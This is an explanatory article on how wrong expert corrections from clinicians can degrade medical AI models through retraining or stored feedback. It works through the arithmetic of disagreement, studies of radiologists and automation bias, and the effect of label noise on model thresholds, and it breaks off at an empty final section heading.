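# Wrong expert corrections in medical AI: how they harm a model and how to detect them

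## How expert corrections enter a medical model

A medical AI model is a program that uses patient data to estimate things such as whether an X-ray shows a nodule, how strongly a heart pumps, or where a tumour ends. Developers build these models from past cases, and some keep improving them after release by having clinicians correct the output. An expert correction is any input a clinician gives to try to change what the model outputs or learns. It can be a new label on an image, a rule about which part of the image to ignore, or a written reply to a chatbot. Clinicians are sometimes wrong, and a wrong correction can harm the patient it concerns. If the model learns from the correction, the error can harm later patients too.

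### A nodule marked as normal

Suppose a chest X-ray model highlights a small spot in the right lung as a possible nodule. A radiologist mistakes the spot for a blood vessel seen end-on and marks the X-ray as normal. The hospital's software stores the image with that label. A month later, the developer retrains the model on a batch of stored corrections, including this one, and installs the new version. The new version doesn't highlight a similar spot in the next patient who has one. A year after the first X-ray, a CT scan of the first patient shows cancer where the spot was.

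The case is invented, but its beginning and end have real counterparts. Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen (2025), in *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, describe a 62-year-old man with a history of smoking whose X-ray the hospital reported as showing no abnormality. Three years and ten months later, a CT scan showed a mass in his lower right lung, which proved to be stage IV lung cancer. When the researchers retrospectively ran AI software on the original X-ray, it highlighted a suspected nodule in the same place. The original radiologist never saw the highlight, and so did not overrule it.

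In the LungIMPACT trial, the people reading the X-rays could see the software's marks. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analyses 93,326 X-rays from five hospital groups in England. Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 558 of the patients. For 53 of these, the software had marked the X-ray as abnormal but the human report was normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays were abnormal according to both the software and the report. This comparison was not in the trial's plan, and "abnormal" covered any finding, so the software may have marked something other than the cancer. The investigators knew of only a few cases in which the human reader was definitely wrong. The developer left the software unchanged throughout the trial, so no correction fed back into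 it.

Most dismissals of this kind are probably right. Expert reviewers in the trial re-examined X-rays on which the software and the report differed on at least one point. They rejected 5,783 of the software's nodule flags and upheld 1,306. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues list end-on vessels, the radiologist's explanation in the invented case, among the common false alarms. A developer who ignored such corrections would lose a lot of good information.

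### Why clinicians correct models

Models trained on historical data can degrade unnoticed as patients, scanners, imaging protocols and clinical habits change, a problem known as dataset shift that Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*. One response is to keep updating the model with new data after it enters clinical use, which Hatherley and Sparrow (2025) call continual learning in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*. Clinicians are an obvious source of that data because they already look at the model's output and often notice its errors first.

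*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about chest X-ray tools. The radiologists considered it essential to be able to give feedback. They wanted to mark an output as right or wrong, show where the error was, and have the option of adding a short comment. Recurring false alarms irritated them most, such as those caused by a nipple shadow or the lead of a heart monitor. The AI experts wanted more detail than right or wrong, but warned that doctors would not use anything that required extra clicks. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong suggest a compromise in which doctors confirm or reject an output with one click, and the location and comment are optional.

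That is sensible interface design, but a developer can't tell from a bare click whether the radiologist recognised a vessel, remembered an earlier scan or hit the wrong button. Giving feedback can also lower people's trust in a system and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the system improves afterwards, according to *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020).

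PACS-AI, the platform that Kadoury and colleagues built, shows what the loop looks like in practice. It runs at six Canadian hospitals and connects to the archive where a hospital keeps its images. The loop has six steps:

1. **Prediction.** The model runs on a new study and the software writes the result into the archive.
2. **Review.** A clinician opens the result in the usual image viewer.
3. **Correction.** The clinician agrees or disagrees, and can supply a corrected label, redraw an outline or give a reason for uncertainty.
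4. **Storage.** The software logs this input against the version of the model that produced the result.
5. **Update.** Developers can reuse the logged input to retrain the model.
6. **Next patient.** The updated model runs on someone else.

At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians left 638 ratings over 13 weeks, covering 14.9% of the results returned, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 cited a missed finding, 33 a disputed measurement, 24 unclear or wordy text, and 14 slowness. A "disagree" in the log is therefore often not a claim about the patient. Kadoury and colleagues add that clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more often than the rest, so a developer who trains on the stored corrections is training on a skewed sample of the model's work.

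### What retraining does with a correction

Most of these models learn from labelled examples. A label is the answer attached to a case, such as "nodule" or "normal". Training is the process of adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that turn an image into an output, until its outputs fit the labels. The loss is the measure of misfit: it is large when the output is far from the label and small when the two agree. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, write the whole procedure in one line:

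$$\hat{\theta} = \underset{\theta \in \Theta}{\arg\min} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such pairs. The parameters $\theta$ take values in $\Theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Training is a search for the parameters $\hat{\theta}$ that minimize the total loss over the dataset.

A common loss for yes-or-no questions is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer. Suppose the model in the X-ray case put the probability of a nodule at 90%. With the label "nodule", the loss on that image is −ln 0.9, about 0.11. When the radiologist changes the label to "normal", the loss rises to −ln 0.1, about 2.30. Retraining then pushes the parameters towards lower nodule probabilities for images like this one, whether or not the new label is correct.

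To know that, someone needs a reference standard, meaning the best available evidence of the true answer for a case. It can come from a biopsy, follow-up or a panel of experts who settle their disagreements. A reference standard can also become out of date. One of the models on PACS-AI uses X-ray video of the heart's arteries to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Its developers checked it in 207 patients against an ultrasound scan done within seven days of the video, and it did worse when the ultrasound came more than two days later.

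The radiologist's "normal" was one person's reading, and the evidence that could overturn it came a year later, long after retraining. A single reading is a weak substitute for such evidence. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* tested nodule-detection software on chest X-rays from a lung screening trial. The trial's radiologists missed 2 of 34 malignant nodules that the software detected.

In active learning, the model selects the cases that the expert labels, usually those it is least certain about. *Towards Integrated Clinical-Computational Nuclear Medicine* (2025) recommends the method because it reduces the number of cases that clinicians must label. But a case that is uncertain for the model may well be hard for the clinician too. If so, the method asks clinicians to label the cases they are most likely to get wrong.

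### Five routes into the model

Chen and colleagues sort expert feedback by whether it changes the dataset, the loss or the parameters in the training formula. They also distinguish observation-level feedback, which concerns particular cases, from domain-level feedback, which describes how the model should behave in general. A radiologist gives observation-level feedback by labeling an X-ray and domain-level feedback by naming the region of the image that matters.

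**A changed label.** The developer replaces the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ with a new one, $\mathcal{D}'$, in which the X-ray is labeled "normal", and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. Adding cases, removing them or giving more weight to some works the same way.

An expert can supply a constraint, a rule about how the model may reach its output, which the developer adds to the loss as a penalty $\mathcal{R}$. The model is then trained on $\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\mathcal{R}$, where $\lambda$ sets the rule's weight relative to fitting the labels. For example, a radiologist might say that nothing outside the lungs should affect the nodule score, and the penalty would then grow whenever something outside them did. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) suggests using such terms to bring the image regions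 a model relies on closer to the outlines experts draw.

The developer can **restrict the parameters** by shrinking or altering the set $\Theta$ of allowed values, so that training can only produce certain models. For example, the developer can drop an input that the expert distrusts. In simple models, where each parameter has a readable meaning, an expert can edit the parameters directly, without retraining.

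A developer can impose the same rule in any of these three ways. Chen and colleagues give the example of an official who wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it serves. A medical equivalent would be that the cancer score must never fall as a nodule gets larger. The developer can add or remove cases until the data show the pattern, penalise violations in the loss, or search only among parameters that satisfy the rule. The choice matters a good deal if the rule is wrong, because other cases in the dataset can outweigh a few misleading examples, and a model can still violate a penalised rule if doing so improves the fit enough, but no amount of data can override a hard restriction on the parameters.

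A developer usually makes this choice when translating the clinician's remark into mathematics. Chen and colleagues stress how unclear that step is, and the developer can get it wrong even when the remark is right. If an expert comments that some factor "usually has limited importance", for example, the developer might generate data in which the factor is unrelated to the outcome, or might penalise the model for responding to it.

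**An expert can change an intermediate finding.** A concept bottleneck model first predicts named findings, such as "nodule present" or "irregular edge", and then derives the diagnosis from them. Chen and colleagues classify these models under changes to the loss, because training has to match the predicted findings to expert labels. But once the model is in use, a clinician can overwrite a single finding, which immediately changes the diagnosis without changing the model's parameters.

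When a doctor types "that is a vessel, not a nodule" to a language model, the correction becomes part of the model's input. It may change the next answer without changing the model's parameters. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (Zhu, 2026) describes image models that work similarly. They outline organs or lesions and take worked examples as part of their input, so a few corrected outlines change their output without retraining.

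### From one patient to the next

Whether a correction outlives the case depends partly on the route and partly on what the software does with it afterwards.

| Route | Affects this case only if | Reaches later patients if |
|---|---|---|
| Changed label | the clinician amends this patient's result and nothing more | the label joins the training data and the developer retrains |
| Term in the loss | (does not apply) | the developer trains with the term |
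| Restricted parameters | (does not apply) | the developer installs the restricted model |
| Changed finding | the clinician overwrites it for this patient | the new finding joins the training data |
| Text | the conversation ends and the software discards it | the software saves it to memory, or the developer trains on it |

An expert's correction can have a lasting effect even if the model is never retrained. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a paper on factory inspection, presents a detector that compares each new image with a stored bank of what normal looks like. An inspector's correction edits the bank, and the edit applies to every later item.

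Zhu proposes that corrections expire by default. A correction seen only once expires with the case. One that a single reader keeps making goes into that reader's personal profile, and only a pattern that several readers reproduce independently enters the shared memory. Zhu concedes that this rule delays learning from a lone specialist who is right. The radiologist's dismissal of the nodule would have expired under this rule unless colleagues also tended to read such spots as vessels.

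A wrong correction becomes an absorbed error when it changes the model's behaviour on cases other than the one the clinician corrected. Storing the correction does not change that behaviour, and retraining on it may not either, since one false label among a hundred thousand can barely affect the outputs. Detecting an absorbed error requires running the old and new versions of the model on similar cases whose correct answers are known from another source.

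Tests of correction systems do not always look for wrong corrections. *Towards Human-AI Collaboration System for the Detection of Invasive Ductal Carcinoma* (2025) describes a system for breast tissue images in which a clinician who disagrees with the model annotates the image and the developer retrains the model. The system was tested on 40 images that the first model had misclassified, so the starting accuracy was 0%. This is a fair test of whether the model learns from corrections. But if the expert's labels were wrong and were also used to score the retrained model, learning the expert's errors would count as an improvement.

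Updating a deployed model can also amplify its errors unless developers work to prevent it, as Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. In the X-ray case, the next radiologist opens an image with no highlight, has less reason to look twice at the spot, and reports the X-ray as normal. The software stores that label too. The label looks like an independent second opinion, although the first mistake helped produce it.

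## How often an expert's correction is wrong

An expert who is right 95% of the time can still be wrong in most of her corrections. She corrects a model only where she disagrees with it, and her mistakes usually make up a larger share of those cases than of all her work. The difference depends mainly on how good the model is.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

When a model and an expert disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a nodule, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the model is right on 90% of cases and the expert on 95%, and that their errors are independent, meaning the expert is equally likely to err whether the model is right or wrong. The expert then wrongly corrects the model on 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of cases and rightly corrects it on 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5%. So the expert corrects the model on 14% of cases, and 4.5/14, or 32%, of those corrections are wrong.

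Write $m$ for the model's error rate and $e$ for the expert's. The share of corrections that are wrong is then

$$w = \frac{(1-m)\,e}{(1-m)\,e + m\,(1-e)}$$

If the model is instead right 98% of the time and the expert is as good as before, $w$ rises to 72%, because she now fixes a wrong answer in only 1.9% of cases but still replaces a right answer with a wrong one in 4.9%.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, because a faint nodule is faint for everyone. Let $b$ be the proportion of cases on which the model and the expert are both wrong. On a yes-or-no question they then give the same wrong answer, so no correction arises, and those cases drop out of both error rates:

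$$w = \frac{e-b}{(e-b)+(m-b)}$$

If the errors are independent, $b = me$ and the formula is the same as before. The table shows how much shared errors can matter.

| Model right | Expert right | Both wrong | Wrong corrections | Right corrections | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.5% (independent) | 4.5% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 90% | 95% | 4% | 1% | 6% | 14% |
| 98% | 95% | 0.1% (independent) | 4.9% | 1.9% | 72% |
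| 98% | 95% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 88% |

Most corrections are wrong exactly when the expert errs more often than the model. Errors that both make on the same case don't change this, because they reduce the numbers of wrong and right corrections by the same amount. They only move the fraction of corrections that are wrong further from one half, in the direction it already leaned.

If the expert overrules the model every time they disagree, the final answers are all hers, so accuracy falls from the model's 98% to her 95%. Similarly, Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported in August 2026 that where AI alone outperformed humans, adding a human to double-check it made performance significantly worse.

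The formulas assume a single right answer, an expert whose view doesn't depend on the model's output, and a correction at every disagreement, but real feedback violates all three assumptions. On a scale with five grades, the expert can replace one wrong answer with another. Clinicians also let many outputs pass without comment, as they did at the Montreal Heart Institute. If they correct the model only when they are confident, and their confidence is usually justified, fewer of their corrections will be wrong than the formulas predict.

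### Who turns out to be right

Radiologists overrule software fairly often. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists reported no pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) in 15.9% of the cases that the AI marked positive, and reported one in 2.8% of the cases that it marked negative. Researchers need a reference standard to find out who was right.

*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary et al., 2026) compared fracture-detection software with radiologists' reports at one hospital. In November 2023, when the radiologists had no access to the software, the two disagreed on 182 of 1,174 cases. The software was right on 1,065 cases overall and the radiologists on 1,085, a difference of 20, so the software was right in 81 of the disagreements and the radiologists in 101. In February 2024, when the radiologists could consult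 the software, they disagreed with it on 144 of 1,143 cases. By the same calculation, the software was right in 76 of these and the radiologists in 68. If the radiologists' reading had replaced the software's in every February disagreement, 53% of those corrections would have been wrong.

Two features of the study weaken that figure. Nobody recorded whether radiologists had looked at the software's output, so a disagreement in February may not have been a deliberate override. The reference standard was also just one musculoskeletal radiologist's reading of the same X-rays. The totals imply that radiologists and software were both wrong on 8 cases in November, about as many as expected if their errors were independent, and on none in February. A fracture too faint for the radiologist and the software to detect may also have been too faint for the reference reader.

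In mammography, biopsies and follow-up give more reliable evidence of whether the radiologist or the software was right. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 250, and the other 250 had a benign biopsy or no cancer diagnosis within 24 months. The four consultants disagreed with the software in 319 of their 2,000 readings, and the software was right in 174 of these, or 55%. It was right in 63% of its disagreements with senior residents and 67% of those with junior residents.

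The consultants and the software tended to make errors on the same readings. Without AI, the consultants were wrong in 17.7% of readings, or about 354. The software was right on 174 of these, so both were wrong on about 180, or 9% of all readings. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 3%. It is unclear from the published table whether the disagreements come from the session with AI or the one without, but using the consultants' accuracy with AI still gives an overlap of about 7%.

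Half of the women in the study had cancer, and the 55% depends heavily on that proportion. If one woman in 100 had cancer, and the consultants and the software kept their respective error rates for women with and without it, the consultants would wrongly contradict the software 1,840 times in 100,000 readings and rightly contradict it 7,887 times. So 19% of their corrections would be wrong. That share would depend even more on the direction of the correction. Only 2% of their dismissals of the software's alarms would be wrong, though each of those errors would be a missed cancer. When they suspected cancer that the software had not flagged, they would be wrong 96% of the time.

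This helps explain why radiologists do much better in studies of routine work. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software flagged a discrepancy with the radiologist's report in 5,289 of 25,104 examinations, and an outside radiologist found a clinically relevant missed finding in only 47 of them. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, software and report differed in 546 of 650 examinations, and the radiologist who reviewed the differences sided with the report in all but two. These numbers can't be read directly as rates of wrong corrections. Many of the X-ray discrepancies were trivial or came from vague wording in the report, and the reviewer spent about three seconds on each. The CT comparison counted differences in the number, size and location of nodules as well as in their presence. In both studies, another radiologist judged the differences without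 a biopsy to confirm the answer.

Software can also be weak on an unusual group of patients. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. At least five of the study's radiologists disagreed with the software on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of them. A majority of several radiologists is stronger evidence than one person's correction, but a developer who discounted corrections because the software was accurate on average would have discarded the ones needed for these patients.

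### How often doctors disagree with one another

Most corrections come from one person, so it matters how often a second expert would make the same correction. For chest X-rays, *CheXthought* (2026) reports that human readers disagreed with AI models about as often as with each other. The overall disagreement rates were 32.3% between humans and models, 31.8% between humans, and 33.8% between models.

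Doctors also disagree about whether a mistake has occurred. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians judged whether other clinicians' work contained an error, and their kappa was 0.260.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the source of disagreements between physicians. In part of HealthBench, a large collection of health conversations for evaluating language models, 186 physicians marked whether a model's responses met stated criteria. They made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion, and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

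The obvious suspects are harsh graders and vague criteria. To separate them, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model of the form

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + r_{\text{criterion}} + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is 1 if the physician marked the criterion as met and 0 if not, $\mu$ is the average, $a$ is how lenient the physician is, $r$ is how easy the criterion is to meet, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. They then divided the variance of the marks, a measure of how much the marks spread around their average, among the three sources. Physicians accounted for 2.4% of it and criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% remained unexplained. Removing the votes of the seven most extreme graders lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

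Borgohain and Mariathas treat the unexplained variance as disagreement tied to particular cases, which overstates the disagreement. Some of the variance exists because some responses met their criterion and others didn't, which would happen even if physicians always agreed. Two physicians marking the same case differed about 22% of the time, which accounts for 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18. By this rough estimate, more than a quarter of the unexplained variance reflects real differences between responses. The main finding, that a few bad graders don't explain the disagreements, still holds, so a developer can't eliminate the disagreements by dropping a few people.

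Missing information was one of the few things that helped predict disagreement between physicians. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. When the uncertainty was reducible, meaning that context was missing or the question was ambiguous, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases. When it came only from true medical ambiguity, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. The odds ratios for disagreement were 2.55 for reducible uncertainty and 1.01 for medical ambiguity. However, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so they leave most disagreements unpredicted.

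HealthBench has no outside reference standard, so it can't show which physician was wrong. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so any dispute between them is a tie. Some of these ties are surely differences of opinion, because about 70% of the criteria, as classified by a panel of language models, were normative, meaning that they concerned what a good response ought to do. If every criterion did have a right answer, one of the two physicians would be wrong in each tie, and the average physician would be wrong at least 11% of the time.

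Where a reference standard exists, it shows that experts make many errors. In Goh and colleagues' study, consultants working without AI identified 68.5% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96% of the women without cancer. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' diagnoses were concordant in 75.3% of readings, and in 48% for atypia, a borderline change in the cells. For CT scans of the neck, *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* describes 25 cases in which two radiologists disagreed about a fracture. The reference standard supported one radiologist in 12 cases, the other in 13, and the software in 15.

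### When neither expert is wrong

A correction can be open to dispute without being wrong. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) distinguishes questions of fact from questions of judgment. Suppose two clinicians are checking an AI-written note. If they disagree about whether it kept the instruction to seek emergency care, one of them has made a mistake, and adjudication can settle it. If they disagree about whether the note is complete enough, they can both have good reasons, and the paper recommends keeping the range of their judgments as information.

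*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) gives an example of such a range. Four AI judges unanimously called 31 responses appropriate. One clinician agreed on 74% of them, and a more lenient clinician on 84%. The gap was wider on responses that two or three of the four judges had approved, where the stricter clinician accepted at most a third and the lenient one between half and two-thirds. If the stricter clinician corrected the model, her colleague would consider many of the corrections needless. With only two clinicians, the gap may reflect their personalities, and individual leniency mattered little in HealthBench.

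In practice, a developer can judge a correction right or wrong only if some evidence could overturn it, as a biopsy could overturn "this is benign". No comparable evidence could overturn "this advice is too cautious", so a developer who trains on that remark is choosing one clinician's policy over another's. That may be a good choice, but it doesn't fix an error, and counting a colleague's opposite view as a wrong correction would inflate the error rate.

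### Four kinds of mistake

Real errors have different causes, and the cause affects how an error spreads through a set of corrections.

A **slip** is a mistake by someone who has the knowledge and information to get the case right. For example, the expert clicks the wrong button or overlooks a visible spot. Evidence comes from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening mammogram and the next appointment. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 such patients and saw signs of cancer in 31.1%. Some of those signs must have been faint, and radiologists find signs more easily when they know that cancer followed, so 31.1% is better read as an upper limit on slips than as an estimate.

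The other 68.9% showed nothing suspicious even in retrospect. These are cases of **missing information**, where the reading was reasonable but the available evidence didn't contain the answer. A smaller review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, classed 41% of 46 interval cancers as truly not visible and 17% as clear misses, with faint or non-specific signs in the rest. A more careful radiologist would still have labelled an image with no visible cancer "normal". That label is false if the model is supposed to recognise cancer, but correct if its task is to report visible signs.

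**Outdated knowledge** produces the same mistake in every patient it applies to. Suppose a doctor learned one threshold for treating a condition and missed its revision. Each time the difference matters, the doctor will confidently correct a model that uses the new threshold. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* names lack of appropriate knowledge as a major source of biased diagnosis, along with striking but irrelevant details. It doesn't separate outdated knowledge from knowledge the doctor never had, so it is unknown how often outdated knowledge is the cause.

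The last kind is **systematic bias**, where errors tend to go in one direction. Goh and colleagues used a set with equal numbers of women with and without cancer. In the cases where the consultants were wrong and the software was right, the consultants had missed a cancer 157 times and raised a false alarm 17 times. Goh and colleagues suggest that radiologists prioritise avoiding false alarms and needless procedures, which can be sensible in a clinic. But when a model is trained on their corrections, the resulting errors all push it towards "normal", whereas random errors push it in both directions.

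These categories overlap, and a stored correction rarely shows which one it belongs to. Experts don't always reproduce even their own answers. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who read the same biopsy twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. The cause could be inattention or cases too borderline to diagnose consistently. HealthBench can't help distinguish the two, because no physician in it graded the same case twice.

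### When the expert accepts a wrong answer

The discussion so far assumes that the expert forms her own view before comparing it with the model's. In practice she often sees the model's answer first, and it shifts her judgment towards that answer, an effect called anchoring. Automation bias is the closely related tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

In the clearest experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was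 correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so the figures don't predict how often radiologists using a real product would make these errors.

Later studies with language models found smaller but still serious effects. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right next step for a breast lesion in 84.0% of assessments when the model's risk estimate was correct and in 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. The decline was mostly among residents early in their training.

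Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of physicians who could consult ChatGPT while working through written cases. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group was offered error-free advice and the other was offered advice with serious errors planted in it. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT. Those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received the error-free advice.

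*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a follow-up trial. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, but the interval is wide, and physicians could also rely too much on the traffic light, since it too comes from language models.

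Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. But a clinician who changes their mind after seeing an AI output isn't always deferring to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some residents said the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, while others said they trusted it more than themselves.

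Experts also anchor on correct output, which helps them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after wrong feedback (9.6 points less among students). Anchoring therefore prevents both wrong corrections to correct output and right corrections to wrong output. A developer who sees few corrections can't tell whether the model is good or the clinicians are following it.

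Experts can also lean away from the model's answer instead of toward it. Medical Economics describes algorithm aversion, a tendency, strongest among highly trained experts, to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This aversion produces extra wrong corrections, whereas anchoring produces false confirmations, which are harder to find because the model and the expert agree.

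In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with the help of a model that was right 97.7% of the time. When the model was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis was right in only 26 readings (21.7%). Some of the other readings would have been wrong without the model too, since the cases that such an accurate model gets wrong are probably hard. The reason makes little difference to the training data, because either way the expert did not supply the right answer in nearly four-fifths of the readings where the model needed a correction.

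*Black Box Warning* cites a study from ordinary practice in which clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of the electrocardiograms, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. If a hospital stored those accepted readings as confirmed diagnoses and a developer retrained the software on them, the software would learn its own mistakes as correct answers.

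## How a wrong label changes the model

A model trained on experts' labels learns how often experts give a label to cases that look alike. When experts make mistakes, that rate differs from how often the label is true. For yes-or-no labels, a short formula gives the difference and shows why some error rates barely affect the model's decisions while others cause errors that more data can't fix.

### What the model learns from wrong labels

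Take all the X-rays that look alike to the model, and let $p$ be the share that really show a nodule. Experts miss a share $r_1$ of the nodules and wrongly mark a nodule on a share $r_0$ of the X-rays without one. The label "nodule" then appears on the nodules they caught, $(1-r_1)p$, and on their false alarms, $r_0(1-p)$. Together these make up a share

$$q = (1-r_1)\,p + r_0\,(1-p) = r_0 + (1-r_0-r_1)\,p$$

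Training moves the model's output towards $q$, not $p$. If the model gives every X-ray in the group the probability $f$, its average loss is $-q\ln f-(1-q)\ln(1-f)$. The slope of this expression, $-q/f+(1-q)/(1-f)$, is zero only at $f=q$, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the experts' labelling rate. Adam and colleagues use the same formula in their 2022 paper on error amplification and credit it to a 1998 econometrics paper by Hausman and colleagues.

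The model reports a nodule when its output exceeds some threshold $t$. As long as $r_0+r_1$ is below 1, this happens when the true probability satisfies

$$p > \frac{t-r_0}{1-r_0-r_1}$$

The table shows the result for a threshold of 50%.

| Nodules missed ($r_1$) | False marks ($r_0$) | Output when the true probability is 90% | True probability needed for "nodule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
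| 20% | 20% | 74% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 58% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 63% | 71% |
| 40% | 10% | 55% | 80% |
| 60% | 0% | 36% | never reached |

*Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* describes a chest X-ray experiment with label errors meant to imitate realistic ones, so misses were four times as likely as false marks. The harshest setting combined a 40% miss rate with a 10% false-mark rate.

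### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

When experts err equally often in both directions, so that $r_0=r_1=r$, the formula becomes

$$q-\tfrac12=(1-2r)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

If $r$ is below 50%, $q$ and $p$ are on the same side of 50%, so at a 50% threshold the model makes the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels. Its probabilities are still wrong, because the label errors pull them towards 50%, and this matters when a clinic acts at a lower threshold. With 20% random error, the output never drops below 20%, so a clinic that investigates every patient above 10% would investigate everyone.

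Random error also makes learning slower. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) gives a formula for how much information a label that may be wrong carries compared with a correct one. When both answers are equally common, a label with a 20% chance of being wrong carries 28% as much information, and one with a 40% chance carries 3%. At the 40% error rate, a developer would need more than 30 times as many labels to learn the same thing.

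Errors in one direction don't cancel out. If experts miss 30% of nodules and never mark one that isn't there, $q=0.7p$, and the model's output exceeds 50% only when the true probability exceeds 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. An X-ray with a 60% chance of showing a nodule gets 42%, so the model classifies it as normal. The consultants in the Singapore mammography study had similar error rates. They missed 31.5% of cancers and raised false alarms for 4% of women without cancer, which also gives a threshold of about 71% if the errors are spread evenly over the cases.

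If experts miss 60% of the nodules in one subgroup, such as patients with scarred lungs, then $q=0.4p$ for that subgroup. Even when a nodule is certain to be present, the model outputs only 40%, so it learns to call the whole subgroup negative. Adding more X-rays labelled by the same experts only makes the model's estimate of that 40% more precise.

That conclusion depends on the threshold. If the clinic acts on scores of 10% or higher, the model still flags patients in the subgroup whose true probability is above 25%. But its scores are unfair to the subgroup, because a patient with scarred lungs and an 80% chance of a nodule gets a lower score than a patient without scarring who has a 40% chance.

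The model must also be able to recognise the subgroup. If it can't, it learns the average miss rate across all nodules. For example, if the subgroup contains a tenth of all nodules and experts miss 5% of the rest, the average miss rate is 10.5%, and the effective threshold rises only to 56%. A more capable model can therefore do worse, because it can identify exactly the patients whom the experts mislabel.

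A developer who knew both error rates could undo the damage by solving the formula for $p$. *A Non-Intrusive Correction Algorithm for Classification Problems with Corrupted Data* (2020) proves that, with enough data, wrong labels have minimal effect if the model is corrected after training. But the proof assumes the developer knows the error rates or can estimate them reliably. Hospitals rarely know these rates for their radiologists in general, let alone for each kind of patient.

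### Why practice is worse than the formula

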